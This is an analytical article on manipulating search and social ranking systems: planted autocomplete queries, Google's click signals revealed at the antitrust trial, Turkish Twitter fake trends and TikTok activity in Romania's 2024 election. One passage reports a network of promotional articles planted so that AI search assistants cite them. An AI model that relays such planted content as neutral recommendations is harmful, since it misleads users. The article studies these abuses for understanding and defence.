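In 2016, researchers demonstrated a different attack, which changes the suggestions that a single victim sees. According to Wang and colleagues, a malicious web page adds searches to the victim's history, and the search engine later offers them as personal suggestions. The attack resembles Xing and colleagues' attack on YouTube histories.

The attacker doesn't have to outnumber other users' queries, so even a popular subject offers little protection. But the victim has to be logged in to the search engine and visit the attacker's page. The suggestion appears only in the victim's account, though family or colleagues may notice it on the screen. In contrast, a phrase in the shared list can reach everyone who types the trigger, including people who have never visited a suspicious site.

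A search engine can protect personal histories by ignoring searches that other websites send through a visitor's browser. This would also block background searches like iXiala's, but it would not stop workers hired to type queries into the search box.

### How the engines respond

In 2018, Google said it might remove predictions it judged to be spam. The autocomplete policies on its current help page cover hateful content, election claims and disparaging terms about named people, among other things. They do not specifically mention planted searches, though Google's general search policies also apply. Google also tries to block predictions that are unlikely to lead to reliable content, such as rumours after a news event, which should make a repeat of the Sutherland Springs predictions less likely.

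Hazen and colleagues at Microsoft describe how search engines filter suggestions with lists of banned terms, patterns such as a person's name followed by an insult, and trained models. If several of the leading candidates for a phrase are objectionable, an engine may offer no suggestions for it. These filters mostly look for offensive content, so a planted suggestion for a legitimate plumbing business would pass.

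Wang and colleagues proposed looking for repeated wording instead. For example, they found 1,446 manipulated suggestions that ended in "by" and a web address. They sent 100 of the detected phrases to Google, Bing and Yahoo, and Google had replied by the time they published.

### Pushing down a damaging suggestion

Some businesses buy planted searches to remove autocomplete suggestions that add a word such as "scam" to their name. Wiideman argues that Google does not intend to change its predictions despite the harm they can do, and surveyed search specialists on how those affected could displace such phrases. The complaint is partly justified, because Google's policy on disparaging terms covers named individuals but not companies in general. A "scam" suggestion is also weak evidence of wrongdoing, since people may search for the phrase only because autocomplete showed it to them.

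The objection to planted queries is that searchers take suggestions as a sign of what the public wants to know. *Dynamics in Search Engine Query Suggestions for European Politicians* (2026) also treats suggestions as an approximate guide to people's information needs, while acknowledging that deliberate searches can manipulate them. A company that replaces the suggestion "scam" with "awards" gives searchers a false idea of what other people are asking.

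The objection is stronger, because planted searches work as well for a fraudulent company as for a wrongly accused one, and searchers cannot tell the two apart. A company can also ask the engine to remove the suggestion, or go to court. Kayser-Bril (2020), in *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation*, reports that a Paris court found Google guilty of slander for suggesting "fraud" after a company's name. Google argued in such cases that suggestions came automatically from users' behaviour and were outside its control, but most of the judges noted that it managed to remove pornographic ones. Suing is slow and expensive, though, and Kayser-Bril found companies offering Mechanical Turk workers small sums to run searches that would displace unwanted suggestions.

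### Autocomplete and AI search in 2025 and 2026

Autocomplete manipulation is still for sale. In October 2025, FatRank, a website selling "Google Suggest Manipulation Packages", called Google's suggestions a huge buzzword among search marketers and said that orders had grown enormously. A seller's claims don't show that the packages work. Nobody seems to have repeated Wang and colleagues' count, so the share of suggestions that promoters manipulate today is unknown.

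Jhaver (2026) interviewed 20 regular search engine users for *Users' Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions*, and they wanted access to the sources behind each suggestion. If search engines showed how many people had searched for a phrase, and over what period, some planted suggestions might be easier to spot.

For AI assistants that search the web, the best evidence concerns planted articles instead of planted queries. Wang and colleagues had earlier found promoters filling hacked websites and free web pages with the phrases they wanted autocomplete to suggest. Sellers now publish articles for assistants to find and cite. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced one Chinese network to 1,985 accounts and an estimated 466,357 promotional articles. When the researchers put shopping questions to nine assistants, between 4.5% and 20% of the cited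 pages that they could retrieve came from the network, depending on how strictly they attributed pages to it. On eight of the assistants, 52% of answers named the network's client, compared with 68% for a leading brand in the same category. The researchers could not tell how many of those mentions the articles had caused, because the assistants might have named some of the brands anyway.

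## Bought clicks and Google's search ranking

Search marketers have argued for years about whether clicks on Google's results change its rankings, and some businesses sell clicks on the assumption that they do. Evidence from the US government's antitrust case against Google has settled part of the argument by showing that Google relies heavily on clicks. It doesn't show that bought clicks work, and the best-known public experiments testing this had weak controls or none.

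### Navboost

Navboost is a Google system that records which pages people click after each query. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (October 2023), Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president who worked on search quality, says under cross-examination that Navboost dates from about 2005 and covers all the queries Google received in the past 13 months. Before 2017 it covered 18 months. The U.S. Department of Justice's call notes, *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), describe Navboost as a lookup table that matches queries to pages and counts what users did.

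Google ranks pages in stages. It first finds tens of thousands of pages in its index that match the query. It then uses Navboost and many other signals to cut these to a few hundred. Finally, machine-learning models adjust the order of those that remain. Nayak insisted several times that Navboost was not the only factor in the second stage, partly because many pages have no clicks.

A page also has to match the query before its clicks count. "You get navboost only after they're retrieved in the first place," Nayak said. In this respect Google is harder to manipulate than Bing was in 2010, when a few clicks made a theatre seating chart appear in the results for a word that was nowhere on the page.

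Navboost keeps separate counts for different places, and for phones and desktop computers. At the trial, a government lawyer read from a 2014 Google newsletter that explained why. On phones, the most clicked result for "norton pub" was about a pub in Rochester, New York, which is little use to a searcher in another city. People on desktops usually meant a publishing company. As a result of the separate counts, clicks from the wrong country should mostly change what people in that country see.

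The table is also very large. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* quotes the court's finding that 13 months of Google's user data is equivalent to more than 17 years of Bing's. By that measure, Google collects about 16 times as much data a month as Bing, so someone planting clicks on Google has far more genuine ones to compete with.

### Clicks in Google's other systems

Nayak agreed that Google's three main deep-learning models for ranking, RankBrain, DeepRank and RankEmbed, also train partly on clicks and queries. Google's *Logging & Ranking* (2023), an internal presentation from May 2020 that became a trial exhibit, describes learning from logs of user behaviour as "the main mechanism behind ranking".

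An earlier exhibit, Google's *Unified Click Prediction* (2023), is a presentation from January 2016 in which the engineer Eric Lehman wrote that Google had relied steadily more on clicks over the past decade. His strategy was to predict which results people would click, promote those results, and then fix the problems this caused. One problem was that people like to click on things that don't answer their query. He wrote in his notes that ranking purely by appeal was the "wrong thing to do, but really, really good at it," and that it would promote click-bait and pornography and push official pages down.

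Lehman preferred clicks for this because there were so many of them. In one of his examples, click data suggested that Google was ranking pages with "dvm" (Doctor of Veterinary Medicine) in their titles too low for queries beginning with "dr". A set of about 15,000 human-rated examples included only a couple of relevant ones, while the click data included about a million. Google was logging about a billion new examples of user behaviour a day, so teaching a model a false pattern on this scale would presumably take a very large number of planted clicks.

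Human judgment also limits how much the clicks count. According to a slide from an expert's trial presentation that the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) published, Google set Navboost's parameters to maximise the grades that human raters gave the resulting rankings. Google had about 16,000 raters around the world. If fake clicks had become so common that clicks no longer agreed with the raters, this process should have reduced the clicks' influence, though it would not have caught manipulation limited to a few queries.

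Clicks may matter less than they used to. Lehman, who left Google in November 2022, told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2023) that some later ranking systems needed much less user data and some needed none. According to Nayak's call notes, some models use 90 or 60 days of data, and RankEmbed was trained on a sample from a single month. Relying less on clicks would make manipulation harder, but a campaign lasting a few weeks makes up a larger share of a shorter record.

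### What Google's staff said in public

Before the trial, Google's employees had given a very different impression. In September 2017, Search Engine Roundtable asked John Mueller, who answers website owners' questions for Google, whether the company used clicks directly in its ranking algorithm, and reported that it did not. In a 2019 comment quoted by the search marketing site Hobo Web (2025), Mueller's colleague Gary Illyes called theories about click-through rate (the share of people who click a result after seeing it) and dwell time (how long they stay on the page) "generally made up crap."

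Udi Manber, a former head of search quality at Google, had already told regulators otherwise. Hobo Web also quotes his testimony from a 2012 Federal Trade Commission document: "The ranking itself is affected by the click data." In his hypothetical example, 80% of people click the second result for a query and only 10% click the first. After a while, Google would conclude that people probably wanted the second result and switch the two.

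The trial evidence showed that Navboost uses past clicks to help decide which pages go on to the next stage, and Lehman testified that user data "may affect the scoring of those individual results". This contradicts the usual defense of the public statements, which relies on the word "directly". Search Engine Roundtable's *US Congress Investigation Suggests Google Uses Clicks & User Data In Search* explained the distinction as Google understood it: the company looked at clicks to check whether its algorithms were working, but did not feed them back into the rankings.

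A narrower defence is more plausible. Google combines clicks with more than 100 other signals rather than simply sorting pages by click-through rate. It has also adjusted for position bias since engineers found that an early click signal favoured results already at the top. And it treats any single click as weak evidence. Lehman called the length of a visit "a pretty noisy signal", because someone looking for a phone number may leave within seconds of finding it, while a video that takes five minutes to get to the point can hold a viewer for longer.

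If "directly" means that a click changes a page's ranking by itself, Mueller's answer was technically defensible but misleading. Illyes's comment is harder to defend. Hyung-Jin Kim, an engineer who spent many years developing Navboost, listed clicks among three fundamental signals of whether a page is relevant. The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) defines that signal as how long a user "historically" stayed on a page before returning to the results. This is dwell time, although "historically" could mean Google has since changed the measure.

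Some people at Google evidently knew that its official position was questionable. *Ranking for Research*, a November 2018 presentation for Google's researchers, told them not to discuss clicks with outsiders and added: "Google has a public position. It is debatable." It gave a legitimate reason for secrecy, that attempts to manipulate results were "continuous, sophisticated, and well-funded", and also mentioned frequent lawsuits. But Google could have protected the details by declining to comment, rather than letting its staff ridicule people who were partly right.

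In May 2024, internal documentation for Google's search software leaked, and marketers took it as further proof that clicks affect rankings. Hobo Web lists fields for good clicks, bad clicks and the "last longest click", which seems to mean the last result that a user stayed on for a long time in a search session. Another field suggests that Google may add up clicks for a whole section of a website as well as for single pages. The leak is good evidence that engineers had created fields for these numbers, but it doesn't show whether every field was in use or how much any of them affected rankings. Kim pointed out that the documentation lacked the curves and thresholds that Google uses to turn raw data into signals.

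### Tests with crowds and hired workers

In April 2014, Rand Fishkin, co-founder of the marketing software company Moz, founded a group called IMEC. The group aimed to run "high-quality, consistent, repeatable experiments" on search engines and social media, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Test Lab For Experimenting With Google's Rankings* (2014), but its best-known experiment did not meet that standard.

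In SparkToro's *Queries & Clicks May Influence Google's Results More Directly Than Previously Suspected*, Fishkin describes a test he ran on the evening of 30 April. A blog post he had published the week before ranked seventh on Google for "imec lab". He asked his Twitter followers to run that search and click on the post, and it rose to first place the same evening. The test covered one page and one query, with no similar page left alone for comparison. Hobo Web describes the gains in Fishkin's experiments as temporary.

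In the group's further tests, pages tended to rise when they received more clicks, but the results were "far less dramatic and conclusive", according to SEO Sherpa's *21 SEO Experiments That Will Change The Way You Think About SEO*. Fishkin worried that Google had tightened its rules after reading about the first test. That is possible, but the later results would also have been weaker if the first was lucky. Fishkin's suspicion is hard to test because it can explain any later failure.

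Fishkin later ran more trials with audiences at events and on Twitter, including one for the phrase "the buzzy pain distraction" during a World Cup match. In a later post for SparkToro, he argued that it was becoming hard to dismiss so many repeatable experiments as special cases or bugs. Repetition strengthens his case if he also counted the failures. But hardly anyone searches for "imec lab" or "the buzzy pain distraction", so even a real effect would be weak evidence about queries that businesses would pay to win.

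Dejan Marketing tried a more commercial query, having the 1,500 Mechanical Turk workers in its autocomplete test also click on the company's test site. Google recorded a spike in clicks and in the number of times it displayed the site, but the rankings didn't change. The company thought a fair follow-up would need more workers and a longer, steadier campaign, and dropped the idea because of the cost.

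The failure doesn't prove that bought clicks are useless. Navboost separates clicks by location, so clicks from workers in India may have counted mainly towards results there. Google may have discarded the workers' clicks, or genuine clicks may have outnumbered them.

### Other reasons a page might rise

The tweet that recruited Fishkin's clickers also publicised his post. Some readers may have linked to it, discussed it or searched for it out of curiosity. Hobo Web reports that Google attributed his results to social media mentions and search volume. Fishkin could have checked this by publicising two similar posts equally and asking people to search for and click on only one of them.

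Rankings also change by themselves, especially for new pages. Fishkin noted that his post had been seventh a week earlier too, which suggests that its position was stable. But he had checked the position only twice, and had forgotten to take a screenshot the first time.

Personalised results can mislead participants, because Google may rank a page higher for someone who has clicked it before, and that person could mistake this for a change everyone sees. Search Engine Roundtable's *Nope. Google Does Not Use CTR For Core Search Rankings* claimed that clicks in general work this way: "My searches and clicks influence me, it doesn't influence you." The trial evidence shows that this is wrong about Google, but personalisation is still a good reason to check results from an account with no history. Fishkin avoided most of the problem by recording his starting position while logged out, in a private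 browser window.

Selective reporting is harder to rule out. Suppose that a page has a 5% chance of jumping several places on any evening for unrelated reasons, and that 20 marketers each test clicks that have no effect. The chance that at least one of them sees a jump is

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

or 64%. The marketer who sees it has a story to tell, while the other 19 will probably say nothing. Success stories from businesses that sell clicks are worth even less, since a seller can choose its best campaigns and often improves the client's website at the same time.

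No convincing test of bought clicks on Google appears to be public, so it is unknown how often they work or how long any gain lasts. For such a test, researchers would start with perhaps 100 pages, each with its own query, and buy clicks for a random half. The clickers would live where the researchers planned to measure the results, and nobody would publicise the pages. The researchers would record every page's position from fresh browsers for some weeks before and after the clicks, and publish all 100 outcomes.

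### How Google limits planted clicks

According to Nayak's call notes, Google avoids simply predicting clicks because they are "easily manipulated" and a poor guide to what improves users' experience. Its spam policies prohibit machine-generated traffic, such as automated queries sent without permission. That rule covers click bots but not people paid to search by hand, so Google has to catch those people through its systems for flagging suspicious clicks.

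Google can also limit the effect of clicks it fails to catch. Kim said that engineers typically pass a signal's data through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends, or another function, and choose a threshold. Nayak's notes describe Google's main signals as sums of the logarithms of simpler ones. Both methods stop a huge count from having a huge effect. The leaked documentation distinguishes "unsquashed" clicks from ordinary ones, and Hobo Web infers, partly from a Google patent on local search, that Google squashes large counts to limit their effect.

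The choice of function determines which queries are vulnerable. The table shows how much 20 planted clicks would add to a page's score under two invented formulas, where n is the number of clicks:

logarithm: ln(1 + n)

S-curve: 1 / (1 + e^(−(n − 100)/20))

| Genuine clicks already recorded | Gain under the logarithm | Gain under the S-curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.04 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
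| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The two formulas use different scales, so figures are comparable only within a column. Under the logarithm, the first few clicks count the most, which leaves rare queries vulnerable to manipulation. Under the S-curve, the first few clicks count for almost nothing, including genuine clicks on rare queries, and a manipulator does best with a page that is already close to the threshold. Google keeps its real thresholds secret.

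Navboost's long click history also offers some protection. If a query brings a page 1,000 genuine clicks a month, 500 planted clicks make up a third of one month's total but less than 4% of the total over 13 months. But planted clicks that get past the filters could stay in the record for more than a year.

A 13-month record also seems to change too slowly to explain a jump in a single evening, like Fishkin's. Hobo Web describes a faster system called Instant Glue, which uses the last 24 hours of data with a delay of about ten minutes. But Nayak testified that Glue handles the other features on a results page, not the ordinary web links that Fishkin was trying to move. If clicks caused the jump, they probably worked through some other system.

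When manipulation succeeds, Google should be able to repair the damage fairly easily. Kim said that engineers build almost all of Google's signals by hand, so they know what to fix if something breaks. Kim saw this as an advantage over Microsoft's more complex machine-learning systems.

### The order to share click data

In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search data with rivals, having ruled the previous year that it had illegally monopolised search. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* explains that "Qualified Competitors" would receive parts of Google's index and data on how users interacted with results. According to early reports collected by Search Engine Roundtable (2025), the shared data would include web addresses, spam scores, and data connected with Glue and RankEmbed. Rivals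 would pay Google's marginal cost, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard, and would not receive its advertising data. The consultancy FGS Global reported that the remedies would last six years and that a technical committee would supervise them.

Google's engineers had warned before the ruling that rivals could use such data to reverse engineer its ranking. Kim said that clicks, web addresses and queries together would make it easy to work out the main components of Google's score, and that rivals could copy thresholds that had taken years of work. Google had similarly complained in 2011 that Bing could watch people use Google and learn how it ranked pages.

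Nayak's argument partly weakens the case against sharing the data. He said that even hundreds of queries with their results would be enough to approximate certain Google signals and start training a model to imitate them, but a rival could collect a few hundred by typing queries into Google, without a court order. The order would still give rivals much more data, including clicks they could not otherwise see. Both engineers were also speaking to an expert and to Google's lawyers during the dispute over remedies, so they had reason to stress how revealing the data would be.

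The data shared with competitors could also help manipulators if it leaked. They could use a record of how many genuine clicks each result receives to work out how many to buy, much as researchers used public view counts to attack YouTube. Spam scores would show which pages Google distrusted. The 2018 presentation to Google's researchers had warned in general terms that search marketers would exploit anything that got out. The risk of a leak depends on how well the approved rivals protect the data. Even without a leak, any planted clicks that Google had failed to remove could now influence its rivals' rankings too.

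In January 2026, Google asked the court to pause the sharing of its search data while it appealed. According to PC Gamer's *'People use Google because they want to, not because they're forced to'*, Google argued that it could never recover trade secrets once it had disclosed them, that sharing would endanger Americans' privacy, and that rivals would have less reason to build their own products. Storyboard18's *Google seeks delay on sharing search data as it appeals antitrust ruling* (2026) reports that Google was willing to comply with most of the other remedies in the meantime.

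In May, Mehta refused the pause for the time being, reasoning that sharing was still months away and so could not cause immediate harm, according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*. The data would be a one-time snapshot. The government must give the court 45 days' notice before any sharing begins, and Google can then ask for a pause again. In October, both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

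The European Commission's order of July 2026 goes further by giving rival search engines and AI chatbots daily records for five years, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*. A daily feed could pass on new planted clicks as they arrive, while an American snapshot would contain only those that Google had missed by a certain date. Google appealed in September, and Schwartz (2026), in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, quotes its objection that the order would expose people's search histories "without sufficient anonymization".

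Licensing of search data in Europe is due to start in January 2027. Search engines that want the data must first pass external audits, but Google faces no equivalent audit. In *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, Rijo reports that DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, has asked who will check Google's figures on its own costs and filtering.

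## Coordinated accounts on Twitter in Turkey and TikTok in Romania

Outsiders cannot see who clicks on Google's results, but Twitter used to release a sample of tweets, along with notices when users deleted them. Researchers used these records to measure how often people in Turkey faked Twitter's trending topics. TikTok has revealed much less about what it recommends and why. People still disagree about how much coordinated TikTok accounts affected Romania's presidential election of November 2024, which the country's Constitutional Court annulled.

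### How deleted tweets created a trend

Twitter, now X, displays lists of words and hashtags that are suddenly becoming popular in a country or worldwide. *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues, 2023) quotes the company's 2017 explanation that it considered how many tweets mentioned a term, how far that number had risen above normal, and how varied the tweets and their authors were. Twitter updated the lists every five minutes.

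*Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2021) showed that Twitter counted deleted tweets when choosing which phrases to list as trending. (Astroturfing means faking grassroots support.) Sellers of fake trends had hundreds of accounts post the same phrase at almost the same moment, then deleted the tweets, usually within ten minutes. The phrase still made the trending list, and by then there was often no trace of how it had got there.

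The timing of the deletions is the best evidence that Twitter counted deleted tweets when it chose trends. The researchers followed 1,650 fake trends in the summer of 2019. In 1,166 cases (71%), the sellers had deleted all the planted tweets in the sample before the phrase reached the trends list. If Twitter had ignored deleted tweets, these phrases would have had little or no support left.

Deleting the tweets also hid them from the people whose accounts the sellers were using. The researchers examined 1,031 active accounts, of which 486 seemed to belong to real people who still tweeted normally, and suspected that the sellers had hijacked most or all of these 486. The 13 owners they interviewed either hadn't known their accounts were being used or hadn't thought it worth doing anything about. The deletions helped clients too. Anyone who clicked on the new trend found an almost empty page,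 so a betting site that tweeted the phrase first would appear at the top.

### How the researchers identified fake trends

The sellers' software filled the planted tweets with random words from a Turkish dictionary, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". To confirm where these tweets came from, the researchers opened an account and signed it up for a free-followers scheme that the sellers had advertised through fake trends. Over six months, the account posted and deleted 563 tweets promoting phrases that were about to trend.

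The researchers then searched the Internet Archive's copy of a 1% random sample of all tweets, which included the deletion notices, and matched it with a list of every Turkish trend since July 2013. The earliest case they found by hand was from June 2015. To find the rest, they counted a trend as fake if it met two conditions:

- The sample contained at least four deleted gibberish tweets with the phrase, which implies about 400 on Twitter as a whole.
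- More than 45% of the gibberish tweets with the phrase had disappeared.

They tested this rule on 851 trends they had already labelled by hand. It flagged no genuine trends and missed about 1% of the 195 fake ones. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the labellers had looked for the same bursts of deleted gibberish. But it is hard to think of an innocent reason for hundreds of people to tweet random dictionary words with the same slogan and delete them minutes later. The bigger weakness is that the rule finds only this kind of fake, so the count would leave out sellers who wrote sensible tweets or didn't delete them.

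The researchers found 19,485 different fake trends from between June 2015 and September 2019, and 108,682 accounts that had helped create them. Many phrases trended on more than one day, so daily appearances totaled 32,895.

### What the percentages measure

For 11 weeks from 18 June 2019, the researchers recorded Twitter's top 50 trends every five minutes. For each day, they calculated what share of the different phrases that reached the top five or top ten was fake. The table gives the daily averages.

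| Phrases that reached | Fake share, Turkey | Fake share, worldwide list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The top five | 47.5% | 13.7% |
| The top ten | 26.7% | 19.7% |

The best-known figures are that 47% of Turkey's top five trends and 20% of the global top ten were fake. EPFL's *Mass scale manipulation of Twitter Trends discovered* (2021), a press release from the researchers' university, omitted the top-five and top-ten limits and described 47% of local trends in Turkey and 20% of global trends as fake. Across Turkey's top 50 between 2015 and 2019, the share was 6.6%, although the researchers thought this was probably an underestimate.

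All these figures are minimums, since a 1% sample misses some attacks, but the summer of 2019 was not typical in Turkey. The researchers began recording five days before a rerun of Istanbul's mayoral election, and the fake share of the top five peaked at 68.4% the next day. They looked for the same pattern in other countries and found no clear cases, so the Turkish sellers alone accounted for about a fifth of the phrases in the worldwide top ten.

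The researchers would have missed the weakest attacks on hashtags, but about 95% of those they detected succeeded. Fake trends typically reached the list about five minutes after the planted tweets, compared with a median of 63 minutes for other trends. They also stayed there for a median of 105 minutes, compared with 60 for other top-ten trends, so users probably saw them more often than the percentages suggest.

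### Who bought fake trends

Elmas and colleagues sorted the 6,566 fake trends of 2019 by subject. About a third advertised illegal or dubious services, mostly betting sites. Another 1,219 appealed to the government, many of them from groups such as food engineers who wanted public jobs, and 802 were political. Çiftlik Bank, a Ponzi scheme that posed as a farming company, promoted itself through 29 fake trends before its boss fled with $129 million.

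The sellers don't seem to have cared about politics. One network of accounts promoted 80 slogans for the governing party, the AKP, and 80 for its main rival, the CHP.

Little is known about prices. The researchers cite a 2020 BBC report that a fake trend cost about £150 in one country, apparently Saudi Arabia, and a 2013 Mashable report that Twitter charged $200,000 for an official "promoted trend". The figures are old and come from different markets, but the gap helps explain why people bought fake ones.

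### Did real users respond?

Normally it is hard to tell whether people tweet about a subject because it is trending or because of whatever made it trend. Fake trends avoid this problem, since nothing has happened in the outside world. Schlessinger and colleagues used 418 of the fake Turkish trends, along with 75 hashtags that party volunteers had promoted in India. They removed the planted tweets and fitted a model that can be simplified as

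log(expected new tweets) = λ × T + β × F + other terms

T is 1 while the hashtag is trending and 0 otherwise, and F is the number of tweets by users who had already seen the hashtag from someone they followed. The other terms account for changes over time and differences between hashtags. λ is the effect of trending. If λ is 0.47, for example, trending multiplies the number of new tweets by e^0.47, or 1.6.

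The study found that trending increased new tweets by 60 to 130% within five minutes, but this was only about one extra tweet a minute. It could not measure how many people read a trend without tweeting about it, and those readers are presumably what a betting site pays for.

A few fake trends had much larger effects. In September 2018, planted tweets made #SuriyelilerDefolsun ("Syrians Get Out") trend. Many genuine users then tweeted about it, mostly to object, and newspapers covered the controversy. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023) reports that at least five academic studies mistook the hashtag for a spontaneous public outburst because the tweets that started it were gone.

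### Twitter's response and the flaw today

Elmas and colleagues reported the attacks to Twitter in July 2019 and June 2020. Twitter acknowledged the problem the first time but, according to EPFL, declined to change anything. The second time, it promised to forward the report to the relevant team and then did not answer follow-up emails.

As a simple fix, the researchers had suggested lowering a trend's rank for each deleted tweet. Reddit probably avoids the problem already, because it ranks posts by the votes that exist when it calculates the ranking.

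Twitter concentrated on removing accounts instead. Elmas counted about 29,000 fake trends and 212,000 accounts between 2015 and 2022. He also found that Twitter had removed or disabled thousands of accounts in a short period at least six times. The sellers soon replaced them, apparently from a reserve. Of the accounts that survived, 65% first took part in an attack more than a year after they were opened.

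The removals may still have helped for a while. The average share of fake trends in Turkey's top five fell from 47% in summer 2019 to 21% in 2020, although demand for them may also have dropped during the pandemic. The share averaged 30% for most of 2021, fell to 10% in March 2022 after a large purge, and was back to 20% by November. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, about 200 accounts pushed a phrase meaning "Elon Musk ruined Twitter" to first place in Turkey's trends and eighth worldwide.

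Elmas reported that the attacks were still going on in April 2023. No later test of the flaw appears to be public, so it is unknown whether X still counts deleted posts when it chooses trends.

X still allows a related trick, in which users repost something, undo the repost and then repost it again, putting the same post back in their followers' timelines. Toya, Sugano and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Attentional DoS*. In a year of data, ending in March 2026, on popular posts that X had classified as Japanese, almost 900,000 posts were reposted three or more times by the same user. Much of the organised activity promoted what looked like commercial spam in Chinese. The later growth in a post's audience depended more on the reach of the accounts repeating it than on the number of repeats, so repetition alone may not achieve much. The researchers did not look at whether repeated reposting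 affected trends.

### The Romanian election of 2024

Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 22.94% of the vote. He had declared a campaign budget of zero. Polls had put his support below 1% at the start of the month and at 10.6% a few days before the vote.

On 4 December, President Klaus Iohannis declassified documents from the intelligence services and the interior ministry about the campaign. Two days later, the Constitutional Court annulled the election and cancelled the run-off between Georgescu and the centrist Elena Lasconi.

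There is good evidence that somebody coordinated accounts on TikTok to promote Georgescu, much less evidence that this changed what TikTok recommended, and almost none that it changed how people voted. People often conflate these three claims.

### Evidence of coordinated accounts and paid influencers

In its *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024), the Romanian Intelligence Service described a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the election. It said that 797 of them were created from 2016 onwards and were almost inactive until 11 November. The note did not list the accounts or explain how the service had identified them. The service also found it suspicious that each account had its own internet address. This could indicate careful concealment, but 25,000 genuine supporters would mostly have different addresses too.

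Organisers of a channel on Telegram, a messaging app, told its members which videos to share and which hashtags and emoji to use. TikTok found 1,183 accounts that had put the same hashtag on all their videos. It told the authorities that 76 of these existed only to promote Georgescu, while most of the others belonged to real people who had posted voluntarily. TikTok also identified 83 accounts that had left 2,912 comments containing Georgescu's name and a particular emoji string. Georgescu's official account had written 23% of these comments. Much of this resembles how music fans organise to promote a song.

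The payments are harder to explain as ordinary enthusiasm. TikTok confirmed that in the month before the vote, one user gave $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu. According to the intelligence service, a South African company also offered influencers €1,000 to share a video. Some influencers did not mention Georgescu, and *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) describes at least one undisclosed campaign in which influencers promoted an unnamed ideal candidate. Paying an influencer is closer to hidden advertising than to faking clicks, because the influencer's real followers see the video whether or not TikTok recommends it more widely.

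It is unclear who was behind all of this. The US House Judiciary Committee's report *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026) cites news reports that Romania's tax authority had traced the campaign's funding to the National Liberal Party, a rival of Georgescu's. That would undermine the theory that Russia paid for it, but the party could have paid influencers without being involved in the Telegram channel or the fake accounts. Ernst reports in *French institute VIGINUM releases report on digital interference in Romania's presidential elections* that companies with ties to Ukraine had paid some of the influencers.

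### TikTok's account of what it removed

On 7 December 2024, TikTok told the European Commission that it had neither found nor received any evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts associated with Georgescu's campaign. In documents that the House Judiciary Committee obtained, TikTok described three covert influence operations during the election period, none of them run from Russia. The only one that promoted Georgescu operated from Romania and had fewer than 2,000 followers.

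TikTok later reported a far larger network. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) describes 27,217 accounts that used a seller of fake engagement to post large numbers of comments supporting Georgescu and the nationalist party AUR. This shows that fake support on the scale the intelligence service had alleged was possible, but this may not be the network the service described. Romania Insider dates the activity to December 2024. If that is when the accounts were posting, and not just when TikTok caught them, they could not have affected the November vote.

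In an update for the second half of December, TikTok (2024) said it had blocked more than 5.3 million fake likes in Romania and removed another 1.5 million, along with 1.3 million fake followers and 59,000 fake accounts. It said it had also acted against a separate network of 4,453 accounts aimed at Romanians. Like other platforms, TikTok is reporting on its own performance, and the totals cover all fake activity, not just political activity.

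A fake like that TikTok blocks should never reach the system that chooses videos, but one that it removes later may already have helped a video spread. Removing fake likes in late December could not undo recommendations that people had seen in November. Twitter's trends had a similar weakness, except that there the manipulators did the deleting.

### Did TikTok recommend Georgescu more?

The most direct evidence comes from the campaign group Global Witness, which tested TikTok's main stream of recommended videos, the For You feed. DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* reports that the feed strongly favoured Georgescu over Lasconi, but that it was unclear how much of the difference came from manipulation and how much from ordinary users' behaviour. Global Witness probably ran its test after the first round, when the two candidates were preparing for the run-off. Georgescu's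 surprise win was major news by then, and ordinary users' curiosity alone could have filled the feed with videos of him.

*The Great Data Standoff* draws on preliminary evidence from journalists and Romanian intelligence that fake engagement triggered TikTok's search recommendations, the phrases it suggests people look up. This would resemble planting phrases in autocomplete. VIGINUM, a French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, concluded that someone had manipulated TikTok's algorithm in Georgescu's favour, according to BTA's *French Report Looks into Manipulation of Social Media Algorithms*.

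As another explanation, the intelligence service claimed that TikTok had treated posts by Georgescu's network as entertainment and shown them without restriction, while filtering out many posts by other candidates. If so, Georgescu's supporters could have gained an advantage simply by not labelling their videos as political, and TikTok's failure to apply its own rules would have mattered more than planted likes and comments.

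Outsiders can't easily tell these explanations apart, because planted comments, real interest and missing labels could all lead to the same feed. TikTok could tell them apart by recalculating its November recommendations without the suspicious accounts, much as Microsoft could have recalculated Bing's rankings without clicks on Google. TikTok may still have the records it would need, since the Commission ordered it on 5 December to preserve data, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024).

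### Did it change votes?

The Romanian Intelligence Service wrote that the TikTok campaign for Georgescu had "managed to ensure his victory in the first round". Its evidence was that his poll ratings had risen at the same time as the activity on TikTok. But a candidate who is gaining support will also attract more attention on TikTok, so we would expect the two to rise together whether the videos won votes or just reflected his growing popularity.

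The polls are also hard to rely on. If the last poll was accurate, Georgescu's support more than doubled in three or four days. If it was wrong, the earlier polls may have been wrong too, and his support may have started growing long before the accounts became active. Some of his supporters' Telegram groups dated from 2022.

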